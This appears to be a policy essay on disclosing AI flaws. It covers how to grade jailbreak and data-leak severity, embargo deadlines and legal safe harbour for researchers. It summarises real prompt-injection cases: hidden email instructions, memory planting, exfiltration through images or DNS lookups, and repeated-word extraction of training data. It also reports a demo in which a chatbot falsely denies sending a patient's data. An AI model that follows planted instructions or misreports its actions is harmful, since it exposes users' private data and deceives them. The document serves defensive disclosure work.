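Resilient Cyber argues that any jailbreak scale will eventually have to account for which data and systems the model can reach. The seriousness of a leak depends mostly on how sensitive the data is, how many people it concerns, what the victim has to do for the exploit to work, and how long it keeps working.

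The sensitivity of the exposed data depends on the deployment as well as the product. The same flaw in the same assistant could expose lunch plans at one company and medical records at another. A developer that can't see what its customers store should grade the leak by the most sensitive data the product is meant to handle, because grading by the average customer would understate the risk to customers such as hospitals.

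Counting only the accounts that leak underestimates how many people are affected, because one mailbox can contain emails from hundreds of people. The number of accounts that leak depends on how many users do what the attack requires. If an attacker can email 5,000 people, 40% of them ask for a summary while the email is in view, and the exploit works half the time, about 1,000 accounts will leak.

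CVSS treats clicking a stranger's link and asking for the day's mail as the same kind of user interaction, though version 4.0 distinguishes them better. Reprompt required the user to click a link, which a cautious person might refuse to do. ShadowLeak required only an ordinary request for a report on the inbox, so caution wouldn't have helped. An exploit like ShadowLeak deserves a higher severity grade than one like Reprompt, even if both work equally often in tests.

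Persistence can make an unreliable exploit dangerous. If an instruction planted in an assistant's memory, as in ZombieAgent, works in only one conversation in ten, it has an 88% chance of working at least once in twenty independent conversations. A finder who reports only the 10% success rate for a single conversation would greatly understate the danger. A developer can delete a planted memory, but a phone number that a model has memorised may remain extractable for as long as the model is in use.

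A company could add the four answers into a single score, but then a low answer to one question would offset a high answer to another. For example, a leak of one person's psychiatric notes affects hardly anyone else, but the company should still fix it the same day. It would be safer to let any one sufficiently bad answer trigger the fastest response.

### Who should do the grading

Developers have a reason to underrate how serious an exploit is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, and that a successful universal jailbreak undermines that claim. Many developers also keep their grading criteria secret, so a finder can't tell whether a low grade reflects the criteria or the company's wish to avoid embarrassment. A published scale helps with this, but Resilient Cyber doubts that people will trust a scale owned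 and maintained by the companies being graded.

The developer has the logs, knows how many accounts have the affected feature switched on, and can start grading how serious a leak is within the hour. Waiting for an outside panel before treating a leak as urgent could expose more people's data.

CNAS proposes that two US government agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and grade its severity. They would assess how many kinds of request it works on, whether it keeps working through long tasks, how many people could obtain it, and how dangerous its output is. Testing across companies would have been useful in June, when the main dispute was over Anthropic's comparison with other models.

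But government graders can have their own interests. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris may have made matters worse because the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, cited the administration's open hostility to Anthropic and questioned whether security was the real motive. A published procedure would make it easier to see whether the agencies were treating companies alike.

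In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed a panel of independent adjudicators to hear appeals over reported flaws. A finder would first send a report to the developer, who could reject it because the examples didn't support the claim, the behaviour was within the model's stated purpose and limits, or the sample was biased. If the finder appealed, the panel could ask the developer for confidential data and examine it without showing it to the finder. If the data didn't refute the report, the panel would recognise the flaw and the developer would have to start work on it.

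This would suit disputes about leaks because the decisive evidence is often in the developer's logs. If a company rates a leak as minor because only three accounts were exposed, the panel could check that number. But Cattell and colleagues designed the panel mainly to decide whether a flaw is real and in scope, and it would weigh severity only in unusual cases. It would also need a severity scale, and for now would have to borrow one that doesn't fit data exposure. Cattell and colleagues expected appeals to be rare, as they are in ordinary software security, where CVE administrators and bug bounty platforms already hear them.

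In August 2024, 495 participants tested the idea at DEF CON, a hacking conference, by looking for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Staff from OLMo's own safety programme judged the reports and awarded the prizes. The institute publishes OLMo's training data, so it had less to keep from an appeal panel than a company like OpenAI or Google would.

The large developers haven't generally adopted the idea. Two years later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still asking them to let an independent expert hear appeals. Under their proposal, a company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and published statistics would include each overruling. The people who have the logs would still make urgent decisions, but the public could see if a company regularly downgraded findings.

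## How long to wait before publishing, and what users are told

A finder who can't persuade a developer that a leak is serious can still decide when to publish. In software security, finders usually set a deadline when they send the report and publish on that date whether or not the company has fixed the leak.

### Deadlines for ordinary software

CERT/CC (2000) told readers of the Bugtraq mailing list that from 9 October it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, even if no patch existed. It still uses this period. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that 45 days is already tough for a large organisation to meet and that a shorter deadline wouldn't realistically help. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system.

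Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. Google (2015) called this a middle-of-the-road deadline when it extended the rule to the rest of the company. The team has adjusted the rule several times since:

- In 2015 it began to offer up to 14 extra days to a company that had a patch nearly ready.
- In 2021 it began to hold back the details for 30 days after a patch, so that users had time to install it.
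- In July 2025 it began to announce, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which company and product the flaw affects and when the deadline expires. Willis (2025) describes this as an alert that contains no technical details.

Under Google Project Zero's 90+30 policy, if a company patches a flaw on day 47, the team publishes the details on day 77. If attackers are already using the flaw, the company has seven days to patch it instead of 90. Google concedes that a week may be too short for a patch, but it is long enough to advise people to switch off a service or restrict access to it.

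A deadline gives the company time to work and a reason not to put the work off. Google Project Zero (2019) explains that its researchers had previously let companies choose the date for over a decade. Many flaws took more than six months to fix, and some were never fixed. From February 2015, when the extra 14 days became available, to July 2025, the team counted 1,927 flaws. Companies fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and 238 in the next 14 days, and the team published the other 60 without a patch. The 238 late fixes suggest that some companies work to the deadline they are given.

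These figures come from the team that made the rule, and they have no comparison group. An older paper, *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, found no good data showing that embarrassment makes companies write more secure software. Faster patching doesn't settle that question, but a deadline is useful if it gets companies to patch sooner. The Zero Day Initiative, which pays finders for flaws, saw companies patch sooner in nine years of its own data and cut its deadline from 180 days to 120, according to eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*. Microsoft argued at the time that faster isn't always better.

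Google has missed the deadline for its own products too. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six overdue flaws, four of them in Pixel phones and one in Android. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* gives 45 to 90 days as the normal range for a deadline and advises both sides to treat it as the start of a negotiation.

### A simple model of waiting

The main risk of keeping a flaw secret is that somebody else finds it. If the chance of this is the same each day, *r*, the chance that somebody has found it after *t* days is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*. For example, if *r* were 0.5%, a number invented for illustration, the chance after 90 days would be about 36%.

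| Days since discovery | Chance that someone else has it |
|---|---|
| 14 | 7% |
| 45 | 20% |
| 90 | 36% |
| 180 | 59% |
| 365 | 84% |

For users, the important number is how many days an outsider has an exploit that still works. Call these exposed days. If the developer fixes the flaw on day *T* and nobody publishes before then, the expected number is

*T* − ((1 − *r*)/*r*)(1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*)

If the finder publishes before the fix, every day from then until the fix counts in full. The dates in the next table are also invented.

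| Finder's policy | Published | Fixed | Expected exposed days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish after a week | Day 7 | Day 21 | 14 |
| 14-day deadline, met | After the fix | Day 10 | 0.3 |
| 90-day deadline, met | After the fix | Day 60 | 8 |
| 90-day deadline, missed | Day 90 | Day 104 | 32 |
| Indefinite silence | Never | Day 240 | 101 |

Silence gives a poor result here because the example assumes that a company under no pressure takes 240 days to fix the flaw. If the company took 60 days anyway, silence would result in eight exposed days, the same as a 90-day deadline. So the case for a deadline depends on whether it makes the company act faster, and Project Zero's experience suggests that it usually does.

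Publishing on the deadline can make things worse in a particular case. If a company needs 150 days regardless, publishing on day 90 leads to 78 days of exposure, compared with 45 if the finder waits. The finder then has a good reason to grant an extension, but if finders regularly did so, companies would learn to ignore their deadlines. A finder can refuse an extension more easily under a rule that applies to everyone.

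Early publication is better than it looks in the table if the company can react quickly. If publishing on day 7 led to a fix on day 10, users would be exposed for only about three days. But a private report that led to a fix on the same day would result in a tenth of that exposure, so publishing first makes sense only if the company ignores private reports. The model also makes early publication look better than it is, because it counts a day when one outsider has the exploit the same as a day when everybody does.

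Real data on software flaws gives a partial check on the invented rate of 0.5% a day. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found that 12.7% of the flaws in their data had a second, independent finder. The rate ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android, and for both products more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. For Android, that is about 13% of flaws in the first month, or 0.47% a day, close to the invented rate. But at most another 9% of Android flaws were rediscovered after that, while the model adds 70 percentage points between the end of the first month and the end of the year.

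The model is therefore about right for Android's first month and far too pessimistic later. The early weeks matter most, including any that the finder spends writing up her results before telling the company. Herr and colleagues, quoted in Naked Security, conclude that companies should patch faster where rediscovery is quick and can take longer where it is slow.

The true rate of rediscovery is uncertain in both directions. RAND found that rediscovery is rare, though Flashpoint objects that nobody can check RAND's closed data. Counts of reports, on the other hand, leave out anyone who finds a flaw and quietly uses it.

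Prompt exploits may well be easier to rediscover than faults in Chrome's code, since they are often written in ordinary language and people can try them without access to the source code. AI agents can also generate and test them automatically. Several cases of rediscovery are known, and the clearest is also the earliest in this section.

### The extraction of training data from ChatGPT

In 2023 Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After many repetitions, the model sometimes switched to unrelated text, some of it copied word for word from its training data, including strangers' contact details. Ordinary prompts had rarely produced such copies because OpenAI had trained the model to behave like an assistant rather than continue text from the web. The repetition seemed to make the model stop behaving like an assistant.

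OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers needed another way to tell memorised text from invented text. They collected about nine terabytes of public web text and searched it for runs of at least 50 tokens (words or parts of words) that exactly matched ChatGPT's output. A match that long is very unlikely to be a coincidence. They spent about $200 on queries, recovered more than 10,000 different passages, and estimated that a larger budget would yield many more.

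The researchers published on 28 November, 90 days after telling OpenAI, as is customary for software. But they had discovered the trick 50 days before reporting it, and the other people who found it did so during those 50 days. At the invented rate of 0.5% a day, the chance of rediscovery would have been 22% by the report and 50% by publication.

One of those people had also posted the trick on Twitter. From then on, the embargo kept secret only that the strange output was real training data, and an attacker who read the post could have worked that out with a search engine. A finder who sees her exploit in public before the deadline should tell the developer at once and ask for an earlier publication date.

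OpenAI later blocked requests to repeat a single word. In January 2024, security engineers at Dropbox found that repeating a phrase of several tokens still produced training data, and OpenAI blocked that too. Nasr and colleagues had warned that such blocks would stop an exploit without removing the memorised text, and a later version of their paper added a second attack that used OpenAI's service for fine-tuning ChatGPT on a customer's examples. Three years after the original attack, work on translated prompts by Nazare and colleagues showed that memorised contact details can still come out of open models by other routes.

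### How long the embargoes lasted

The table adds six later cases in which the finder showed that private data could leave a product. Finders don't always publish the date of their report.

| Finding | Product | Reported | Fixed | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data extraction | ChatGPT | 30 August 2023 | No date announced | 28 November 2023 |
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | By June 2025 | 11 June 2025 |
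| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 | 14 January 2026 |
| Claudy Day (Oasis) | Claude | Not stated | One flaw of three by publication | 18 March 2026 |
| Hidden outbound channel (Check Point) | ChatGPT | Not stated | 20 February 2026 | 30 March 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 18 August 2026 |
| ReLeak (three flaws) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September, 11 and 15 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 |

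Aim Labs waited about five months to publish EchoLeak, a delay that Adir Gruss, a co-founder of the company, called very long for a flaw of this kind. He told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that Microsoft had needed time to find the right teams and explain the problem to them. Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. Aim decided to hold its research until the fix was complete, hoping that other companies with similar flaws would then "wake up".

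This protected Copilot's users, but those other companies went five months without a warning. Gruss worried most that the same attack would work on other agents, and he named Salesforce's as an example. Willison described a similar leak in that agent in September 2025. Aim could have kept the details of the Copilot attack private and still warned Salesforce in the spring that an email or web form could make an agent send out data through an image.

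Varonis waited even longer with CoSnitch, which it reported in December 2025 and published about eight months later, on the day Microsoft shipped its patches. Under Project Zero's deadline, Varonis would have published in March. By then it had already published Reprompt, which used the same kind of link to put a prompt into the same product. Anyone who read about Reprompt in January had good reason to look for other links that did the same thing, and one existed until August. Neither company has reported any sign that an attacker found it.

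Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a leak from the isolated computer on which ChatGPT runs code. The computer couldn't open web pages, but it could look up domain names. A lookup passes the requested name to whoever runs the domain, so an attacker who owned a domain could have ChatGPT put private data in the name it looked up. In a demonstration, a custom version of ChatGPT posing as a doctor sent out a patient's name and its own medical assessment. The chatbot answered no when the user asked whether it had sent the data anywhere.

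OpenAI confirmed that it had already identified the underlying problem itself, so this is another case of rediscovery. Other developers also had a public warning about such lookups six months before OpenAI's fix. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists an August 2025 finding by Rehberger that Claude Code could leak data in the same way.

Oasis Security published its attack on Claude before Anthropic had fixed all the flaws it used. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes three: a link could put invisible instructions into a prompt, Claude could upload a user's data to an attacker's Anthropic account, and a claude.com address could forward visitors to any other site. Anthropic had fixed the first, so the full attack no longer worked, and was still working on the other two. The page had the same wording about the fixes after an update on 27 May, ten weeks after publication.

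Publishing the upload route did little extra harm, since Rehberger had described much the same route in 2025. Publishing the forwarding address is harder to defend, because Luz gave its exact form and a scammer could have used it to make a malicious link look like Anthropic's without attacking Claude.

ReLeak came from the EchoLeak team, now at Cato Networks. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* gives the range of reporting dates in the table, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives the three repair dates from Cato's timeline. The quickest repair therefore took between 28 and 50 days, and the slowest between 87 and 109. Although the flaws were in the same product, the quickest repair would have met a 90-day deadline with at least 40 days left, while the slowest might have missed it.

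### Quick repairs and repairs with no end

Project Zero's extra 30 days give people time to install a patch. Users don't have to install a server-side fix, so there is one less reason to wait. This suggests that embargoes should be shorter for AI services than for phones or operating systems.

The known repairs were slow, taking 135 days for Reprompt and 81 for ZombieAgent. Both were server-side and so took almost no time to deliver, which means most of the delay must have come from understanding the flaw, finding the right engineers and testing the repair. Some of that work is unavoidable, but a developer can often reduce the danger before it is finished by turning off outside images or the feature that lets a link fill in a prompt. It seems reasonable to ask for a temporary block within days and allow longer for the full repair.

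Some flaws cannot be fully fixed. In August 2025 Rehberger published one report a day on AI tools, mostly coding agents. Willison found that an alarming number of the companies behind them had not fixed the flaws within the 90 or 120 days Rehberger allowed. In most of these cases, it seemed that a fix would have made the tool much less useful. Willison considers some of the tools insecure by design.

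An embargo that lasts until the fix would never end for such a tool. The same is true of the weakness behind EchoLeak, the model's inability to reliably tell instructions from other text. Microsoft still hasn't solved that problem, and ReLeak exploited it again about eighteen months after Aim's first report. A finder can avoid an endless embargo by tying it to the particular route by which data leaves, which the developer can close, and by setting a date when it ends even if the developer hasn't closed that route.

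Sometimes a developer replies that it won't fix the flaw. Google Project Zero then publishes the details, reasoning that a company that doesn't consider something a security flaw has no reason to keep it secret. The team has found that companies assess its reports more carefully as a result. This works well for a disputed bug that endangers nobody. But if the assistant does send out private files, the people whose files are exposed had no part in the decision, and the finder should warn them without publishing a working attack.

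### CVEs and silent fixes

CISA and its partners address their 2026 guidance to online services as well as software makers. They advise companies to issue CVEs for flaws in their products, whether their own staff or outsiders found them, and to avoid silent fixes, in which a company repairs a flaw without telling anyone. The reason to issue a CVE is less obvious for a hosted service, because CVEs help customers find out which patches they need, and customers of a hosted service don't install the patches themselves.

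The usual objection to silent fixes is that people won't install a patch they haven't heard of. That doesn't apply to fixes a developer makes on its own servers, but the guidance also gives accountability and customers' trust as reasons for openness, and those apply to any product.

Microsoft now issues CVEs for at least some flaws that it fixes on its own servers. Rewterz's *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Expose Data* (2026) reports that Microsoft published three on 7 May 2026 as part of an effort to be more open about cloud flaws, and that customers did not need to take any action. CoSnitch also received a CVE, with a severity score of 8.8. Check Point Research and Luz mention no CVE for their findings in ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak without telling even the finder.

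The public may learn little from a CVE. The summary in GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) is a single sentence stating that an attacker could use command injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot to disclose information over a network. A law firm can't tell from this which files were at risk, for how long, or what to look for in its logs. When Cato published ReLeak, more than two weeks after Microsoft had finished the repairs, two of its three CVE numbers still had no public record, so customers had to rely on Cato's report.

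A finder can sometimes get a CVE without the developer's help. CERT/CC will assign one in a case it coordinates if the company declines to, or if no affected company has the authority to issue its own.

### Why deployers need to know

When the assistant's developer blocks the hidden email, the law firm from the opening example doesn't have to install anything. But the block doesn't recover the forty documents already sent out. The firm needs to know the dates during which the attack worked and have some way to recognise it, to search its own mail for similar messages.

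The effects of an attack can also outlast the fix. Part of CoSnitch let a web page plant instructions in Copilot's permanent memory, where they would remain until the user deleted them, even after a password change. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reported that users did not need to do anything because Microsoft had made the fix on its own servers. This is true of new attacks, but unless Microsoft also searched existing memories, anyone attacked before August would still have had to find and delete the planted instruction, and few people look at those settings.

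Finally, deployers who hear about a leak have more reason to limit the damage from the next flaw. In August 2026 Varonis published RovoBlast, a leak in the assistant that Atlassian builds into its office software. Customers can't remove this assistant completely. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* that Varonis instead advised steps such as disconnecting unused services, keeping legal and personnel files out of the assistant's reach, and switching off its web-browsing agents.

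A company can tell its customers about a data exposure directly, without publishing anything that would help an attacker. In early 2026, an ordinary programming error caused Copilot to summarise emails that customers had labelled confidential. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that Microsoft issued a service advisory naming the affected mail folders, and apparently contacted affected users while it was still rolling out the repair. The same kind of notice would work for a prompt exploit.

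### The developer's reasons for silence

When companies say little about an exploit, their most common reason is that customers don't need to do anything. Microsoft said this in its statement on EchoLeak. But a deployer may have a lot to do even if it has no patch to install, as in the law firm's case.

A company may also say that it has no harm to report because nobody has used the flaw. Microsoft said that EchoLeak had not affected its customers, and it was better placed than anyone else to know. But some of these attacks leave few traces. Varonis warns that a change to Copilot's memory produces no log entry that a customer's security software would flag, and Check Point's demonstration shows that asking the assistant does not help detect an attack. A company that says nobody has used a flaw should therefore say which records it searched.

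Notices could also cause pointless alarm. Willis admits that Project Zero's early announcements may bring unwelcome attention to companies when no one else can fix their flaws, and most makers of hosted assistants are in that position. He replies that software flaws no longer surprise or alarm people. That's probably true of security staff, but a patient whose hospital uses an affected assistant might be more alarmed, and a bare announcement that a flaw exists wouldn't tell her whether her records were at risk. Early notice is more useful to deployers, who can restrict the assistant while they wait for a fix.

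The strongest reason for silence is that attackers learn from publications too. That is a good reason to leave out some details, at least for a while, but it doesn't justify concealing that the flaw existed.

### What to publish and what to hold back

Under its original policy, CERT/CC published flaws after 45 days but, as Government Technology reported at the time, continued to withhold exploits (code that shows how to use the flaws).

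Project Zero, by contrast, publishes sample code. It argues that the code helps defenders test their systems, and that attackers gain little because turning a typical report into a working attack takes a lot of skill. But it also notes that attackers who reuse published bugs prefer those that need little further work, such as design and logic flaws. Most prompt exploits are of that kind. An attacker can paste the text of a published email into a new one and change the address where the data is sent, so Project Zero's claim that attackers gain little doesn't apply.

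For the office assistant, the researcher could divide her findings like this:

| Information | When to publish |
|---|---|
| The product, the kind of data at risk, and settings that reduce the risk | At the deadline, even without a fix |
| How the data left, the success rate, the dates, and what the developer changed | Once the developer has closed the route |
| The exact text of the email | Some weeks after the fix, once the developer and makers of similar products have tested variations |

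If attackers are already using the exploit, the information in the first row shouldn't wait for a 90-day deadline. Deployers need it within days, as in Google's seven-day rule, so they can switch off the affected feature.

The exact text of an exploit prompt should eventually be published, because outsiders need it to check the repair. Radware showed with ZombieAgent that OpenAI's repair of ShadowLeak was too narrow, and other researchers can run similar checks only if they know the original attack. The delay is mainly for the benefit of other companies. Varonis published a working CoSnitch prompt on the day of Microsoft's patch and warned that its method of questioning an assistant about its own defences would apply to other products. The developers of those products got the warning at the same time as everyone else.

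When an exploit extracts training data, the personal details the model produced should also stay unpublished, even after a fix, because the people concerned can't easily change their names or move house. The finder can report how many passages she extracted and how she verified them, and use passages without personal data as examples. If the developer has no complete fix, the finder should also withhold the prompts that extract the most data for longer, but give a date when she will reconsider.

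## Legal protection and confidentiality agreements for those who report

A finder who publishes on her own deadline may lose the company's promise not to sue her, and she may already have broken its rules while testing. Anyone who opens an account with an AI company accepts its terms of use, and Longpre and Appel point out that these may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". Read broadly, a ban on automatic data collection could cover a script that sends the same prompt a hundred times to measure how often it works. Asking a model for harmful output also breaks developers' usage policies, even if the person asking intends to report it.

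A company can punish a researcher without going to court by closing their account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Gary Marcus and Reid Southen, who is also a co-author of the paper, as evidence that companies have suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Losing an account also stops all of a professional AI researcher's other work on that model. A talk on the same proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, adds that some researchers worry about their chances of getting a job at these companies.

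### What the law forbids

In the United States, the main worry is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. It has close to a dozen grounds for liability and no exemption for research, according to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025). In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the Act to people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, excluding those who misuse access they already have. The risk of prosecution has fallen for many kinds of research, but companies can still sue for breach of contract or for interfering with their property. It is still unclear how the Act applies to attacks on AI models.

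*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that jailbreaking is hard to call hacking, because someone who rephrases a refused request is asking a question that the model answers, without faking a password or bypassing any restriction in the code. That seems right for a model's trained refusals, but it is less clear whether it holds for separate systems that block requests, such as Anthropic's classifiers.

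The argument also offers little protection to someone who finds a data leak. A person who prompts a shop's chatbot to open another customer's order gets information from a part of the system that is off limits to them, which is close to what the Supreme Court left illegal. The researcher with the office assistant is much safer because the account and the documents are her own.

US copyright law forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. It has an exemption for good-faith security research, which the government reconsiders every three years. HackerOne supported a similar exemption for AI research, as Cohen and Sherrets explain in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. The Copyright Office recommended against the AI exemption in October 2024, mainly because the obstacles researchers described came from the platforms'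 control over their services. This suggests that copyright law is a smaller threat to most people who find exploits than the platforms' terms of use.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to try to access computer data knowing that one has no authority to. As enacted, it has no defence for good-faith research, but the security minister said in December 2025 that the government was looking at adding one. EU law requires member states to criminalise deliberately bypassing a security measure without permission, except in minor cases, and largely leaves the protection of researchers to each country. Belgium has protected researchers since 2023, on conditions that include prompt reporting.

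Other EU rules require critical infrastructure operators and software makers to have a process for handling reports, as Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) note in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*. But a company's duty to accept a report doesn't protect the person who sends it.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart, storing or forwarding personal data counts as processing it, so a finder who keeps a file of extracted phone numbers may need a legal basis for doing so. In Britain, it is also an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain personal data without the consent of the organisation that controls it, although there is a defence if the public interest justified it. Keeping one screenshot with the address blacked out is much easier to defend than keeping thousands of extracted passages.

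### What safe harbour covers

In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to prosecute people whose conduct was, and was meant to be, good-faith security research. It defined this as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security or safety. The department can change this policy at any time, and the policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or other countries, or prevent companies from suing.

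The policy's wording leaves it unclear whether much AI research is covered. An email with hidden instructions that steals files plainly exposes a security flaw. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a poison may do so too, if a model's refusal counts as a security measure. A test showing that a model gives worse medical advice to women probably doesn't, even if the problem affects many patients. HackerOne had asked the department how the policy applied to AI, and HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy didn't necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) criticise Congress for leaving a similar gap by encouraging companies to protect security research but not AI safety research.

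OpenAI partly filled this gap. In November 2025 its security bounty paid nothing for jailbreaks and other "model issues", but its safe harbour covered people who researched them within its rules. OpenAI also stated that such testing was authorised, which protects researchers more than a promise not to sue because liability under the CFAA depends on authorisation.

Anthropic offers a narrower safe harbour, which covers research "in accordance with this Policy". Its disclosure policy excludes adversarial testing of its models, yet Anthropic also invites people to email it jailbreaks, so a person who accepts the invitation can't be sure of protection. Anthropic alone decides whether a finder acted in good faith. It also requires finders to have obeyed all applicable laws, so the safe harbour is little help to someone unsure whether her testing was legal.

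Both companies also ask finders to keep their findings confidential until they get permission to publish. OpenAI aimed to give it within 90 days. In May 2026, the terms of Anthropic's security bounty set no period, although Anthropic writes that it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. A finder who works to a fixed deadline, as Project Zero does, may therefore have to choose between the deadline and the safe harbour. She can try to avoid this by putting the date in her first report and asking the company to confirm in writing that she will keep the safe harbour if she publishes then.

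These rules are a poor fit for training-data extraction. OpenAI's terms required anyone who came across other people's data to stop testing, report it at once and delete every copy, so Nasr and colleagues would have had to stop when they first extracted someone's phone number, long before they had 10,000 passages. In the same terms, OpenAI invited academic papers on the disclosure of training data and offered a reward in "very limited cases", but it did not explain how a researcher could write such a paper without breaking the rule.

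HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action, waive some of its terms of use, and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over the authorised work. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* adds that a company shouldn't decide by itself what counts as good faith and can't withdraw protection retroactively. Anthropic's "sole determination" clause doesn't meet the first of these two conditions.

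HackerOne automatically applies its older safe harbour for security research to new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. In HackerOne's May 2026 record of Anthropic's security bounty, the field for the AI version was blank, which suggests that Anthropic hadn't adopted it.

The AI version also covers only systems that the company owns or controls. If the shop adopted it, the developer of the model behind the shop's chatbot could still object to the testing. OpenAI's permission is similarly limited, because anyone who tests tools connected through the Model Context Protocol must follow the terms of the other companies involved. No company can waive the rights of the customer whose address appeared on the screen. However, HackerOne suggests that a clear statement of authorisation may help to distinguish research from a reportable data breach under some privacy laws, which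 would give the company a reason to make one.

### The proposals of 2024 and 2025

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" (Longpre et al., 2024) asks AI companies not to sue researchers (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour) for good-faith research that follows the company's disclosure rules.

The technical commitment is harder to keep because a test can look exactly like an attack. Anthropic says Fable 5's filters should block red teaming (testing a system by attacking it) and bug bounty work, among other activities, until the company has better ways to restrict access to people it can trust. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could vouch for researchers, or that companies could let people challenge a suspension through a transparent process. Vouching would keep an academic's account open but wouldn't help a customer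 who finds a leak by accident. Both could appeal a suspension, but only after losing access.

The paper's evidence that fear holds research back comes from informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues. The discussions describe people choosing milder attacks, waiting to see what others could do without consequences, and sharing results only with close contacts. This is plausible and would help explain why so many findings never reach a developer. But the discussions don't measure how much research is lost, and the people reporting the problem wanted the protection they were proposing.

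In March 2025, 34 authors published a broader plan, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Longpre and Appel's summary lists contributors from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and Bugcrowd, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The plan kept the legal safe harbour and supplied wording that companies could copy. Companies that used it would promise to take no legal action unless there was evidence that a researcher had broken the testing rules. That is firmer than a promise that depends on the company's opinion of the researcher's good faith.

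The group also wanted a standard report, a shared centre to pass reports on, and bounties for safety flaws as well as security flaws. It asked companies to let people report anonymously and still discuss the repair, which an ordinary email address doesn't allow. A month earlier, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) had found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing.

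Different organisations have since adopted different parts of the plan. FLARE-AI provides the standard report, and CERT/CC does some of the coordination. OpenAI's Safety programme pays for some safety flaws, though not for jailbreaks. HackerOne cites the 2025 paper as one of the sources for its AI safe harbour.

Protection against losing an account has made the least progress. Anthropic's jailbreak bounty comes closest to providing it, by giving accepted participants free access to a version of the latest model for authorised attacks. They must first sign a confidentiality agreement.

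### Confidentiality after the fix

That bounty now pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. OpenAI (2026) runs a similar programme, which became permanent in July with a top reward of $50,000. Both require a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that these agreements can stop a finder from discussing the problem even after the company has fixed it, and leave it unclear whether she may warn other companies whose models have the same weakness.

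The programme pages largely support Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) lets participants reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's express consent to disclose any jailbreak outside the programme, "even resolved ones". Taken literally, this forbids participants from telling OpenAI about a jailbreak that also works on ChatGPT unless Anthropic consents, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave are being cautious when they call the position ambiguous. Anthropic may share or publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely.

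OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (April 2026) uses shorter but equally broad wording, placing all prompts, completions, findings and communications under the agreement. The July announcement mentions an agreement but does not describe what it covers. These pages only summarise what participants sign, and the full documents may contain exceptions or an end date.

The terms compare as follows.

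| Programme | Confidentiality agreement | When the finder may publish | Warning other affected companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Yes | With consent, even after a fix | With consent |
| OpenAI bio bounty (April 2026 wording) | Yes | No date given | No exception given |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme | No | Once the timing is agreed | Allowed |
| Anthropic security bounty | No | After written confirmation | Allowed for similar flaws in their services |
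| OpenAI security bounty (November 2025) | No, but silence is a rule | With permission, which OpenAI aims to give within 90 days | No exception given |

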